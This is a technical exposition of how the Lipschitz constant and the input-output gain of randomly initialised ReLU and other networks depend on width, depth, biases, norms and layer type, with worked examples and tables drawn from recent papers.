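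With equal widths there is no such gain, because the widths cancel against the variances and the logarithms remain. For the example network, the logarithms contribute a factor of about 22,000, which is larger than the product of the hidden layers' top singular values, about 18,000. Including the output row by multiplying by its length would add another factor of √N.

Geuchen and colleagues avoid the √N by keeping the output row random, as in the search over v above. For one hidden layer, they show that the Lipschitz constant is within a fixed factor of √d with high probability, for almost any width and any distribution of the biases.

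The lower bound uses the fact that a ReLU network with one hidden layer has at least half the Lipschitz constant of its linear counterpart. Far out along the direction in which the linear network's output rises fastest, the units whose input rises in that direction are on and the others are off. Far out in the opposite direction, the two groups swap roles. The ReLU network's slopes in these two places add up to the linear network's slope, so at least one of them is at least half as large. The linear slope is about √(2d), and half of that is about 0.71√d. The theorem states a weaker bound of 0.18√d.

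To prove the upper bound, we can treat each hidden unit's weights and bias as a point in d + 1 dimensions. An input switches on the units whose points lie on one side of a hyperplane. Two inputs give nearly the same v if only a small share of the units, weighted by their contribution to v, are on for one input and off for the other. By a standard result about the VC dimension, which measures how flexibly a family of sets can divide points, the number of hyperplanes that differ from one another by more than this share depends on the dimension but not on the number of points. The width therefore does not appear in the bound, which leaves √d.

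For deeper networks, Geuchen and colleagues could not keep the two estimates this tight. They limit the length of v by the product of the top singular values and count all the masks, which gives

E[Lip(f)] ≤ C (2√2)^L √L √ln(eN/(d+1)) √d

for some constant C, when N is greater than d + 2. Compared with the product bound, this essentially replaces the √N of the output row by C√(Ld ln(eN/(d+1))). In the example network, 100 becomes 75C, so there may be no gain at all. At a width of one million, 1,000 becomes about 101C. Their lower bound for deep networks is √d/4, for symmetric biases and N at least of order dL². The gap between the two grows exponentially with depth.

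An earlier result had suggested that the exponential was an artefact of the proof. *Deep Networks and the Multiple Manifold Problem* (Buchanan, Gilboa and Wright, 2020) proves a Lipschitz bound as an auxiliary step. For zero biases, the bound is of order √(d ln N) and does not grow with depth, provided N is at least of order d⁴L ln⁴N. Zero biases help because doubling the input then doubles every hidden vector and leaves the masks unchanged. The gradient therefore depends only on the input's direction, so it is enough to bound it on the unit sphere, which a finite net can cover.

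### The upper bound of order √(d ln(eL))

Dirksen and colleagues replace ln N with ln(eL) and lower the required width to order dL⁴ ln²(eL). They count only the masks that make a noticeable difference to v, rather than all of them.

The main tool is Dudley's inequality. Let M(r) be the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the set of all vectors v. The expected maximum of W_L·v is then at most a constant times the sum of r√ln M(r) over the scales r = …, 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, …. The proof approximates the v that maximises W_L·v in steps, first by a nearby point of a coarse net and then by points of finer and finer nets. A fine net has many points, but a step between two fine nets is short and can change W_L·v only a little.

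The number M(r) comes from the following argument.

1. Cover the unit sphere of inputs with a net of spacing ε, which takes roughly (3/ε)^d points, and do the same for the directions z. At any fixed input, the hidden layers of a wide enough network stretch all d directions by at most a constant. If N is large enough, this holds at all the points of the net at once.
2. Move from an arbitrary input x to the nearest net point x*, and count the units that switch on or off. For each unit in the first hidden layer, the inputs at which it receives exactly zero form a random hyperplane through the origin, and the unit switches only if the hyperplane passes between x and x*. For two fixed inputs at an angle θ, the expected share of such units is θ/π. At an angle of 0.01, about 32 units out of 10,000 switch.
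3. The count has to hold for every x, not just for one pair. A 2015 theorem of Oymak and Recht provides this. With high probability, any two inputs closer than about δ/√ln(1/δ) differ in at most a share δ of the units. The same estimate applies in later layers, because nearby inputs still have nearby hidden vectors there.
4. Change the masks from those of x to those of x* one layer at a time. This writes the difference between the two Jacobians as a sum of L terms, each of which passes only through the switched units of one layer. A share δ of the units carries at most about √(δ ln(1/δ)) of a vector's length, even for the least favourable choice of units. The whole Jacobian therefore changes by at most about L√(δ ln(1/δ)).
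5. To keep this change below r, it is enough to make δ about r²/L², apart from a logarithm. The net then has a number of points whose logarithm is of order d ln(L/r), and so does M(r).

Putting this into Dudley's inequality gives √(d ln(eL)). The spacing of the net shrinks like a power of L, but the exponent has little effect because the bound depends only on the square root of the logarithm of the net's size.

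At scales r below about 1/√(L ln(N/d)), the argument no longer works, and Dirksen and colleagues go back to counting all the masks. The logarithm of that count is of order Ld ln(N/d), and its square root multiplied by such a small r adds only a term of order √d. The exponential factor also disappears, because steps 1 to 4 bound the length of v at every input without multiplying top singular values. If the network is wide enough, the hidden layers together have a Lipschitz constant below a fixed number, whatever the depth.

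### The matching lower bound

The gradient at a fixed input gives √d, so the remaining question was whether the true constant includes the factor √ln(eL). *Near-optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, had bounds that differed by a factor logarithmic in the width and linear in the depth. A later revision still left a gap of √ln(eL) for zero biases. The researchers gave that revision to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked whether the gap could be closed. The model suggested a new approach and drafted a proof, which the researchers checked and rewrote.

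The proof uses Sudakov's inequality, a counterpart to Dudley's. If a set contains M vectors that are pairwise at least r apart, then the expected maximum of W_L·v over the set is at least a constant times r√ln M. Reaching √(d ln(eL)) therefore requires about L^d inputs whose vectors v differ by at least a fixed amount. That many inputs fit on the sphere with a spacing of order 1/L. It remains to show that moving the input by a distance of order 1/L changes v by at least a fixed amount.

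A rough calculation for very wide networks shows how much the response to a small step can differ between nearby inputs. In a network with ten hidden layers, if two inputs are at an angle of 0.1 radians, about 3% of the units in each layer are on for one input and off for the other. If both inputs are moved by the same small step, perpendicular to both, the two responses start out identical. Each layer then lowers their correlation by about 3%, to 0.73 after ten layers, where they differ by almost three quarters of their length. In general, with L hidden layers and an angle of order 1/L, a share of order 1/L of the units differs in each layer, and over L layers this adds up to a fixed share of the response.

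Turning this into a proof is difficult because the masks depend on the same weights that determine the response. With one hidden layer, we can avoid this dependence by considering only inputs whose first coordinate is zero. Their masks do not depend on the first column of W₀, which determines the response to a change in the first coordinate. This does not work with more layers, because W₁ affects both the response and the next mask.

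The new approach avoids masks by comparing the outputs at two inputs a small distance apart. For a fixed direction ν and any unit input x perpendicular to it, the points x − hν and x + hν are 2h apart, so the change in the output between them, divided by 2h, cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant. The proof takes h of order 1/L and replaces v by the corresponding difference of hidden vectors, divided by 2h.

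The distance between two such differences depends only on the inner products of hidden vectors, which barely vary between draws of the weights in a wide network. For example, if two unit inputs are at an angle θ, their inner product after one hidden layer is close to (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π. Applying such formulas layer by layer shows that inputs at least a fixed multiple of 1/L apart give differences that are a fixed distance apart. Sudakov's inequality then gives the lower bound.

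The two bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − exp(−c d ln(eL)), for some constant c, if the biases are zero, d is at least 3, d ln(eL) is above a fixed number and N is at least of order dL⁶ ln(eL). Taking the maximum over all inputs therefore raises the gradient's length only from order √d to order √(d ln(eL)).

### Kaiming scaling and the example network

When the biases are zero, rescaling the weight matrices extends the theorem to other Gaussian initialisations. For Kaiming initialisation the factor is √(2/d), which turns √(d ln(eL)) into √(2 ln(eL)). The Lipschitz constant is then of order √ln(eL), which does not depend on the input dimension d.

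Under the LeCun rule, every weight is smaller than under Kaiming initialisation by a factor of √2. With L + 1 matrices, this makes the Lipschitz constant smaller by a factor of 2^((L+1)/2), so it shrinks exponentially with depth even though the product bound doubles with each layer.

The table applies the conversion to the sizes of the example network, with the theorem's unknown constant set to 1.

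| Rule | Gradient length at a fixed input | Theorem's formula | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-out variant | 10 | 18 | 1,800,000 |
| Kaiming | 1.41 | 2.6 | 255,000 |
| LeCun | 0.031 | 0.057 | 5,600 |
| Glorot | 0.0062 | 0.011 | 1,100 |

The example network does not meet the theorem's condition, so the estimates in the third column are unproven. The next table gives the width that each result requires for 100 inputs and ten hidden layers. Every condition except the one in the first row contains an unspecified constant, set to 1 here.

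| Result | Condition on N | Required width |
|---|---|---|
| Geuchen and colleagues, upper bound | more than d + 2 | 103 |
| Geuchen and colleagues, lower bound | dL² | 10,000 |
| Dirksen and colleagues, upper bound | dL⁴ ln²(eL) | 11 million |
| Dirksen and colleagues, lower bound | dL⁶ ln(eL) | 330 million |
| Buchanan and colleagues, upper bound | d⁴L ln⁴N | 1.5 × 10^15 |

The example network, with 10,000 units per layer, is at least 1,000 times too narrow for the new upper bound and 33,000 times too narrow for the matching lower bound. A network with 330 million units per layer would be impractical, since each square matrix would have about 10^17 weights. Even with two hidden layers and 100 inputs, the condition for both bounds requires a width of about 10,800 times the unknown constant.

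For the example network, the rigorous range is still wide. The constant is at least about 1.4 by the fixed-input gradient and very likely below 332,000 by the product bound. The theorem makes a value near the lower end plausible. Its conditions are sufficient, and the high powers of L in them come from the method of proof. It does not show that the constant is large in narrower networks.

The theorem gives the scaling of the constant once a network is wide enough. Going from ten hidden layers to twenty raises √ln(eL) by 10% but multiplies the product bound by 32,768. For a fixed depth and number of inputs, increasing the width does not change the order of the constant, so the √N in the Kaiming product bound is not evidence that wider networks are more sensitive at initialisation.

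### Networks with biases

Setting a network's biases to zero cannot increase its Lipschitz constant. For large r, the biases have little effect relative to the size of the input rx, so f(rx)/r approaches the output of the zero-bias network at x. Any stretching in the zero-bias network therefore also appears in the original network, far from the origin. The lower bound √(d ln(eL)) thus holds for any distribution of the biases, under the same condition on the width.

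Biases could make the constant larger, because they create more masks. A zero-bias network with one input has at most two slopes, one for positive inputs and one for negative. With biases it can have many, which makes it more likely that at least one is steep.

How much larger is not settled. For hidden biases drawn independently from one fixed symmetric distribution, such as a Gaussian or a uniform one, Dirksen and colleagues prove an upper bound of order √(d(L + ln N)), again for wide networks. For ten hidden layers of 10,000 units, √(L + ln N) is 4.4, compared with 1.8 for √ln(eL). (The example network is too narrow for this theorem as well.)

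The extra √L comes from the region near the origin, where the biases matter. The proof sets the radius of this region by bounding the top singular value of each matrix by 3. The effect of the biases could then triple at every layer, so the radius grows like 3^L. The log-size of a net for such a ball is of order dL, which contributes √(dL) to the bound. The product of worst-case gains therefore enters the bound only through a logarithm. The true constant may well grow more slowly than this bound.

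Multiplying all the biases by a positive number α turns f(x) into α f(x/α), which has the same Lipschitz constant. The conversion factor √(2/d) therefore still applies to these bounds.

With one hidden layer the question is closed. The order is √d for any biases.

### Other ways to measure the input change

For images, it's often more natural to limit the change in each pixel than the Euclidean length of the whole change. The p-norm of a vector is (|x₁|^p + … + |x_d|^p)^(1/p), which is the Euclidean length for p = 2 and becomes the largest absolute value of any entry for p = ∞. The corresponding Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the gradient's q-norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This q-norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries for p = ∞, and the largest of those values for p = 1.

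Dirksen and colleagues prove matching bounds for every p under the same conditions as for p = 2. In the fan-out variant, these bounds have order √(d ln(eL)) for p up to 2 and d^(1−1/p) √ln(eL) for larger p. Under Kaiming scaling, this gives the following orders.

| Input change measured by | Fixed input | Worst input |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes (p = 1) | √(ln d / d) | √ln(eL) |
| Euclidean length (p = 2) | 1 | √ln(eL) |
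| Largest change in one entry (p = ∞) | √d | √(d ln(eL)) |

For p = 2 and above, the worst input is only a factor of order √ln(eL) more sensitive than a fixed one. For p = ∞, the sensitivity is already large at a typical input. With 784 pixels, the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to about 32. Changing every pixel by 0.01, with the signs chosen to change the output most, therefore moves the output by about 0.32, although the gradient's Euclidean length is only 1.41.

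For p = 1, the choice of input matters much more. At a fixed input, the gradient's length is spread over all d entries, so no single entry is large. But a wide network has exponentially many clearly different gradients, and at some inputs a single entry accounts for a constant fraction of the length. The gradient at a fixed input therefore underestimates the Lipschitz constant by a factor of order √(d/ln d), even with one hidden layer.

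These cases were also the hardest to prove. For p below 2, the previous lower bound needed a width of order C^L d L^(4L+10) for some constant C. With d = 100 inputs and L = 10 hidden layers, the required width is of order 10^52 even if C is 1.

### Smooth activations

ReLU networks are difficult to analyse because their units switch on and off as the input changes. If the slope of the activation changes gradually, as it does for tanh, a small change in the input changes the Jacobian only a little, and there are no switched units to count.

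Evangelidis and Krahmer (2026), in *Width Independent Bounds for the Local Lipschitz Constant of Deep Neural Networks*, prove an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant of networks with smooth activations and Gaussian weights. The local constant considers only inputs from a limited region. The bound does not grow with width, but according to Dirksen and colleagues, it grows exponentially with depth. Like the ReLU proof, their proof combines Dudley's inequality with a covering argument.

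For zero-bias ReLU networks, the order of the constant is known in both width and depth, but only when the network is extremely wide. For smooth activations, the bound controls the dependence on width but may greatly overestimate the dependence on depth. Evangelidis and Krahmer also extend their bound to all of training in the lazy regime, where the weights stay close to their starting values. Dirksen and colleagues leave the corresponding question for ReLU networks open.

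## What changes when depth is large compared with width?

The upper bound of Dirksen and colleagues requires the width to grow at least as fast as the fourth power of the depth. A network with 100 hidden layers of 100 units falls far short of this. In such a network, random variation that would average out in a wide layer accumulates from one layer to the next. Most of these networks shrink small changes to a fixed input, even though Kaiming initialisation keeps the mean squared gain at exactly 1.

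The squared gain is the squared length of a small change after L layers, divided by its squared length before them. We choose the input and the direction of the change before drawing the weights. Unless stated otherwise, the layers are square, with N units, ReLU activations and Kaiming weights.

### Why the order of limits matters

The squared gain of L layers is a product of L independent random factors, one per layer. Each factor has mean 1 and variance 5/N.

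If we fix the depth and let the width grow, every factor approaches 1, and so does their product. The gain of a very wide network is therefore almost deterministic.

If we instead fix the width and let the depth L grow, the sum of the logarithms of the factors is close to L times their average, by the law of large numbers. This average is negative because the logarithm of a fluctuating quantity with mean 1 is below zero on average, so the squared gain falls exponentially with depth in almost every network. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) gives a simple example. If each layer multiplies a quantity by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the mean stays at 1, but most networks lose 1% every two layers, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. A few networks with unusually many factors of 1.1 keep the mean at 1.

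The Lyapunov exponent is the limit of ln(gain)/L as the depth grows at fixed width. A positive exponent means exponential growth and a negative one exponential decay. Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026), in *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, proved that the limit exists for the length of a signal in leaky ReLU networks with zero biases. If the leaky ReLU has slope a for negative inputs, the exponent under Kaiming initialisation is approximately −C/(4N), where

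C = (5 − 2a² + 5a⁴)/(1 + a²)².

C is close to 5 for small slopes. With a = 0.01, the exact exponent at width 64 is −0.020, as the approximation predicts. At width 8 the exact exponent is −0.214 but the approximation gives −0.156, so very narrow networks lose signal faster than it predicts.

The theorem fails for plain ReLU because all N units in a layer can be off at the given input, with probability 2^(−N), and then no signal passes through the layer. In an infinitely deep network, this is certain to happen. At width 100 it takes about 10^30 layers on average, so we can ignore it, but a network with 100 layers of 10 units has a 9% chance of containing such a layer.

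### Depth and width growing together

Hanin and Nica studied the case between these two limits, where depth and width are both large. They proved that the logarithm of the squared gain is then close to a Gaussian variable with mean −β/2 and variance β, where

β = 5 (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_L)

and n₁, …, n_L are the layer widths. For equal widths, β = 5L/N. The formula applies to Gaussian weights, and other symmetric weight distributions change it only slightly, through the first layer.

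We can check the constant 5 directly. Each unit contributes 2/N times g² if it is on and nothing if it is off, where g is a standard Gaussian. Leaving out the factor 2/N, the contribution has mean 1/2 and mean square 3/2, so its variance is 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4. Multiplying by N units and by (2/N)² gives 5/N. Without the masks, the same calculation gives 2/N. To find the mean of the logarithm, we use ln(1 + ε) ≈ ε − ε²/2, where ε has mean 0 and variance 5/N, which gives −5/(2N) per layer. This agrees with the exponent of Kogler and colleagues, which is half as large because it describes the length rather than its square.

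When width and depth are both 100, β is 5. The error term in Hanin and Nica's theorem shrinks so slowly that the theorem guarantees little at this size. But the layers are independent, so we can compute the mean and variance of the logarithm directly. They are about −2.54 and 5.2, close to the theorem's −2.5 and 5.

The table uses the Gaussian approximation for layers of 100 units.

| Layers | Mean squared gain | Median | Exceeded by 2.5% of networks | Share of networks above 1 |
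|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.1 | 36% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 10⁻¹¹ | about 10⁻⁵ | 0.02% |

At 100 layers, the median network shrinks a change to about 29% of its original length. The 13% of networks with a squared gain above 1 account for 87% of the mean squared gain, and the 1.3% with a squared gain above 12 account for half of it. The standard deviation of the squared gain is about 11, so even an average over 100 random networks is an unreliable estimate of the mean.

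The typical gain, defined as a root-mean-square, therefore differs noticeably from the median gain once L is comparable to N. In the earlier example network, which is 1,000 times wider than it is deep, the median squared gain is 0.9975, so the difference hardly matters.

Gradients behave the same way. With 100 inputs, 100 hidden layers of 100 units and one output, the median length of the gradient at a fixed input is about 0.4, compared with 1.4 for a shallow or very wide network.

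### Gradient entries and narrow layers

A network can respond unevenly to its separate inputs, which the gain along one direction does not measure. Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, studied the individual entries of the input-output Jacobian. With d inputs and a ReLU after the output layer, as in Hanin's networks, the mean square of each entry is 1/d at any depth. But the mean fourth power grows exponentially with the sum of the reciprocals of the hidden widths. For Gaussian weights, Hanin's bounds put the coefficient of this sum in the exponent between 1/2 and 18. For the gain along a fixed direction, the later formula of Hanin and Nica gives a coefficient of 5.

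Hanin also considered the variance among the squared entries of a single network's Jacobian, because large variation between networks would be manageable if one could choose a suitable learning rate for each network after drawing its weights. Averaged over random weights, this variance is exponential in the same sum, so one network can be very sensitive to some inputs and barely sensitive to others.

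A single narrow layer can contribute much of this sum. A layer of 10 units adds 1/10, as much as ten layers of 100 units. For a given depth and total number of hidden units, the sum is smallest when all hidden layers have the same width. Hanin reports that, in 100 training runs per architecture on handwritten digits, networks with a larger sum took longer to reach 20% accuracy.

### How the singular values spread

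The Jacobian at a fixed input has many singular values, and each has its own Lyapunov exponent. For products of N by N real Gaussian matrices without masks, the exponents have been known since the 1980s. Liu, Wang and Wang (2018), in *Lyapunov exponent, universality and phase transition for products of random matrices*, quote the formula. With entry variance 1/N, the kth exponent is

½ [ln(2/N) + ψ((N − k + 1)/2)],

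where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large arguments.

Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, extended this to products with random masks. In their model, each unit is on with probability p, independently of the weights, and the weights have variance σ². To avoid the layer that blocks everything, they keep only masks with at least r active units. If r is well below Np, this restriction hardly matters, and the exponents for k up to r are

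γ_k ≈ ½ [ln(2σ²) + E ψ((t − k + 1)/2)],

where t is the random number of active units and E averages over it.

The derivation tracks how layers change volumes. The product of a matrix's k largest singular values is the largest factor by which it stretches a k-dimensional volume. For a Gaussian layer with t active units, the average logarithm of the factor by which it scales a fixed k-dimensional volume is known exactly. Over many layers this gives γ₁ + … + γ_k, and subtracting γ₁ + … + γ_{k−1} leaves γ_k.

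For Kaiming weights at width 100 with p = 1/2, the formula gives γ₁ = −0.013, γ₂ = −0.023 and γ₁₀ = −0.116. A fixed direction shrinks at the rate given by the top exponent, because almost every direction has some component along the one that the product stretches most. Near the top, neighbouring exponents differ by about 1/N, so the ratio of the second singular value to the first shrinks roughly like exp(−L/N). The singular values become noticeably spread out once the depth L is comparable to the width N. Haas and colleagues prove that each such ratio tends to zero as the depth grows, so a very deep, narrow network responds to small changes around a fixed input almost entirely along one direction.

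### The finite-depth correction

The exponents describe the limit of infinite depth. For a finite number of layers, Haas and colleagues add a correction:

E[ln s_k] ≈ Lγ_k + d_k − d_{k−1},

where s_k is the kth singular value of the product, d₀ = 0, and d_k is minus the average logarithm of the absolute determinant of the top-left k by k block of a random orthogonal matrix. The paper's statement of the theorem has the opposite sign, but its proof gives the sign shown here.

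Joining two long products shows where the correction for k = 1 comes from. The direction in which the first product's output is longest is at a random angle to the direction that the second product stretches most, and the logarithm of the cosine of this angle averages −d₁. At width 100, d₁ is 2.93, so multiplying the two norms overestimates the norm of the combined product by a factor of about 19. This loss occurs once per join, so it appears as a constant and not as a change in the exponent.

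The same reasoning bounds the top singular value at any depth. A fixed direction's gain is at least s₁ times the cosine of its angle to the most-stretched direction. Taking average logarithms gives E[ln s₁] ≤ Lγ₁ + d₁. At width 100, the typical top singular value (the exponential of the average logarithm) is therefore at most 5.3 after 100 layers and 0.00006 after 1,000. The wide-network formula from free probability, √(2eL), would give 23 and 74. So growth like √L lasts only while the depth is well below the width, and exponential decay eventually replaces it. For 100 layers, the product of the layers' top singular values is about 10^45.

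Haas and colleagues tested their predictions at width 128 and found that the logarithms of the leading singular values changed almost linearly with depth, as predicted. They also compared the output directions of a whole product with those of its later half. These directions should agree more closely as the singular values spread, because the later layers largely determine which output directions are stretched most. In examples without masks, a correlation measuring this agreement rose from 0.26 for two layers to 0.84 for twenty.

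### What does not depend on the ratio of depth to width

For wide matrices without masks, the kth exponent is close to ½ ln(1 − k/N). The Lth roots of the squared singular values are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. Hanin and Jiang (2025), in *Global Universality of Singular Values in Products of Many Large Random Matrices*, proved this limit however fast L and N grow relative to each other. They assume independent entries with mean 0, variance 1/N, a suitably bounded fourth moment and a bounded probability density, so the weights need not be Gaussian. The density condition excludes weights such as random signs, because a long enough product of such matrices would contain one that is not invertible.

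In a product of 100 such matrices, half the singular values are below 0.5^50, or about 10⁻¹⁵. This overall shape is compatible with the Fuss–Catalan law for a fixed number of wide matrices, which also spreads out as more matrices are multiplied.

The fluctuations of the top singular value depend on the ratio of depth to width, L/N. For products of complex Gaussian matrices, Liu and colleagues proved that these fluctuations are Tracy–Widom when L/N tends to zero, as they are for a single matrix. When L/N tends to infinity, the logarithm of the top singular value has Gaussian fluctuations, and each fixed positive ratio has its own limiting law. Hanin and Jiang note that it is unknown whether these local laws hold for other weight distributions. For whole networks, *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) describes the joint limit of depth and width as largely open.

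### Can a larger variance compensate?

A slight increase in the weight variance can bring the Lyapunov exponent to zero. For ReLU layers, the variance must be multiplied by about exp(5/(2N)), or 1.025 at width 100. The median squared gain then stays near 1, but the mean rises to about 12 over 100 layers. The correction shifts the distribution of the log squared gain without changing its spread, so no choice of variance keeps both the mean and the median at 1.

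Kogler and colleagues tested this correction on networks with 100 layers of 10 units each and a leaky ReLU of slope 0.1. Standard Kaiming initialisation shrinks the signal in such networks by a factor of thousands or more. A far larger share of the corrected networks than of the standard ones learned to classify handwritten digits.

In Caesar's experiments at width 64, a similar correction did little for plain ReLU. With 32 layers, it raised the mean accuracy on handwritten digits from 91% to 92%. With 96 layers, networks reached 49% without it and 48% with it. At that width, the correction changes the median signal length only about sixfold over 96 layers. It also doesn't stop deep ReLU networks from mapping different inputs to nearly the same direction. Caesar's own initialisation uses a leaky ReLU whose slope limits this effect. With 96 layers, its mean accuracy was 92.5% over the 79 of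 100 networks that did not diverge.

### From one input to all inputs

These results imply that adding layers to a narrow, Kaiming-initialised network makes it less sensitive at most inputs, even though the product bound keeps growing.

Some of these results extend from a single input to a curve of inputs. *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* (Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick, 2021) proves that the average length of a curve's image shrinks slightly with depth. The length of the image is the integral of the gain along the curve, so its average depends only on the average gain at each fixed point. In the Gaussian approximation, the average gain is exp(−β/8), which is 0.54 for 100 square layers of 100 units.

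However, the Lipschitz constant depends on the largest gain over all inputs. The masks for an input chosen to maximise the gradient depend on the weights, so the results of Hanin and Nica and of Haas and colleagues, which rely on independent masks, do not apply.

The gain can differ substantially between inputs. For deep tanh networks, Caesar found that only about two fifths of the variance in the logarithm of the squared gain is common to all pairs of nearby inputs in a network. The rest comes from differences between pairs, so a network that shrinks most changes to its input can still stretch some of them.

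For the network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden layers of 100 units and one output, the gradient at a fixed input typically gives a lower bound of about 0.4 on the Lipschitz constant, while the product bound gives an upper bound of about 2 × 10^45. Results for fixed inputs or fixed masks cannot lower the upper bound, because they do not rule out a very large gradient at some input, even when the gradient is tiny at almost every other input.

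## Which other layers and initialisations change the bound?

The product bound applies to any chain of layers that each have a finite Lipschitz constant. A different layer type or weight distribution changes only the factors in the product. This can change the bound greatly while barely affecting the network's sensitivity at a given input.

### Orthogonal weights

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix. Such a matrix preserves the length of every vector, so all its singular values equal 1, and a product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. For a network of orthogonal matrices without activations, the product bound therefore equals the Lipschitz constant, and both are 1 at any depth.

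Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, compared products of orthogonal matrices with products of Gaussian matrices, whose singular values spread out with depth. They used the term dynamical isometry for a Jacobian with as many singular values as possible close to one constant. When they trained linear networks with up to 100 layers on handwritten digits, the number of training steps needed grew with depth for independent random weights, but not for orthogonal matrices.

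ReLU networks lose this property because their orthogonal matrices need a scale of √2 to keep the typical gain at 1. Each square layer then multiplies the product bound by √2, so L layers multiply it by 2^(L/2). Pennington and colleagues found that the largest squared singular value of a very wide network's Jacobian at one input is L^L/(L − 1)^(L−1), which is about eL for large L. The table compares this with the earlier Gaussian values.

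| Layers | Gaussian: Jacobian norm at one input | Product bound | Orthogonal: Jacobian norm at one input | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.33 | 8 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 5 | 5.22 | 181 | 3.49 | 5.66 |
| 10 | 7.38 | 32,768 | 5.08 | 32 |
| 20 | 10.4 | 1.07 billion | 7.28 | 1,024 |

With two layers, the orthogonal network reaches its product bound even at an input chosen in advance, because some changes to the input pass through both masks almost unaltered. No change passes through three or more masks almost unaltered.

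Switching from Gaussian to orthogonal matrices divides the product bound by 2^L, but the Jacobian norm by only about √2 when the network is deep. In the example network with 100 inputs and ten hidden layers of 10,000 units, making the nine square matrices orthogonal would lower the bound from 255,000 to about 500. The gradient at a fixed input would still have a length of about 1.4.

An activation that is linear for most of its inputs gives a smaller bound. Hard tanh returns its input between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range. If a share p of the units is in the linear range, the orthogonal matrices need a scale of only 1/√p, and the product bound is p^(−L/2). Pennington and colleagues point out that p approaches 1 as the signals get smaller, so one can choose p ≈ 1 − 1/L. The product bound then stays near √e ≈ 1.65 at any depth, though the network is almost linear at initialisation.

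They also trained networks with 200 layers of 400 units on small colour images. Orthogonal tanh networks with a squared scale of 1.05 learned several orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks. The product bound over the hidden layers is about 130 for these tanh networks and about 10^30 for orthogonal ReLU networks. Choosing orthogonal or Gaussian weights made little difference for the ReLU networks, as the similar Jacobian norms in the table suggest.

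### Convolutions

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of the image and uses the same weights at every position. Suppose the image is S by S pixels with c_in channels (numbers per pixel), the patch is k by k, and the output has c_out channels. The fan-in is k²c_in, so Kaiming initialisation gives each weight variance 2/(k²c_in).

Huang and colleagues give a version of their theorem for convolutions, in which a layer whose weights have standard deviation σ contributes the factor

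σ (S√c_in + (S − k + 1)√c_out).

This grows with image size. With Kaiming weights, 3 by 3 patches and equal numbers of input and output channels, it is about 29 for images 32 pixels wide and 210 for images 224 pixels wide.

This growth cannot be real. If a layer has one input channel and one output channel, its output is the sum of nine shifted copies of the image, each multiplied by one weight. Shifting an image does not increase its norm, so the layer's largest singular value is at most the sum of the absolute values of the nine weights. Under Kaiming initialisation that sum averages 3.4 for any image size.

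The proof by Huang and colleagues misapplies Gordon's inequality, which requires a matrix with independent Gaussian entries. They write the convolution as one large matrix with c_in S² columns and c_out (S − k + 1)² rows, and insert these dimensions into the inequality. But most entries of this matrix are zero, and the others repeat the same few weights across many rows.

Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, found the singular values exactly for periodic convolutions, where a patch that runs off one edge of the image continues at the opposite edge. The calculation uses waves:

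1. A periodic convolution turns a wave of one frequency into a wave of the same frequency. It can mix the channels, but it never mixes frequencies.
2. For each of the S² frequencies, a c_out by c_in matrix describes how the channels mix. Each entry is a sum of k² weights, multiplied by complex numbers of absolute value 1.
3. The singular values of the layer are those of all these small matrices taken together.

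This makes the Gaussian case easy. Different entries of one small matrix use different weights, so they are independent. Each has variance k² × 2/(k²c_in) = 2/c_in. The top singular value of each matrix is therefore close to

√2 (1 + √(c_out/c_in)),

which is the value for a fully connected Kaiming layer with c_in inputs and c_out outputs. For equal numbers of channels it is 2.83 instead of 29. Over ten layers, the difference compounds to a factor of about 14 billion.

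The layer's top singular value is the largest over all frequencies, so it is slightly higher than the value at a typical frequency. With 256 channels and 32-pixel images, Gaussian concentration puts it below about 3.3 with 99% probability. Larger images do not raise it indefinitely, because they only sample the small matrix at more frequencies, and that matrix is a smooth function of frequency that depends only on the k by k weights.

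Most convolutional layers in practice pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping around. Sedghi and colleagues treat the periodic layer as an approximation to these. The periodic calculation gives a valid upper bound for a zero-padded layer if we apply it to a slightly larger image. Padding the image with zeros, applying the periodic convolution and cropping the result gives exactly the zero-padded layer, and neither the padding nor the cropping increases the norm. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) adjusts the periodic layer's singular values to approximate those of layers without wrap-around.

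A common shortcut, which Sedghi and colleagues criticise, reshapes the weights into a k²c_in by c_out matrix and uses its top singular value. The entries of this matrix are independent, so Gordon's inequality applies. For 3 by 3 patches and equal channels, it gives √2(1 + 1/3) ≈ 1.89. The convolution's true top singular value is about 2.83, so the product of the shortcut's values across layers is not a valid bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

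The Fourier method also needs little enough compute to use on trained networks. For 256 channels and 32×32-pixel images, it takes roughly a million times fewer operations than decomposing the full matrix. *Fantastic Four* (2019) gives the formula for unequal numbers of channels, and *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) proposes a method whose compute grows linearly with the size of the problem.

### Pruned and correlated weights

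Repeated entries are an extreme form of dependence between weights. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* studies weights that depart less from the independent Gaussian case, in fully connected ReLU networks at a fixed input. Its theorems apply at fixed depth as the width n grows, and they assume that the masks are independent of the weights.

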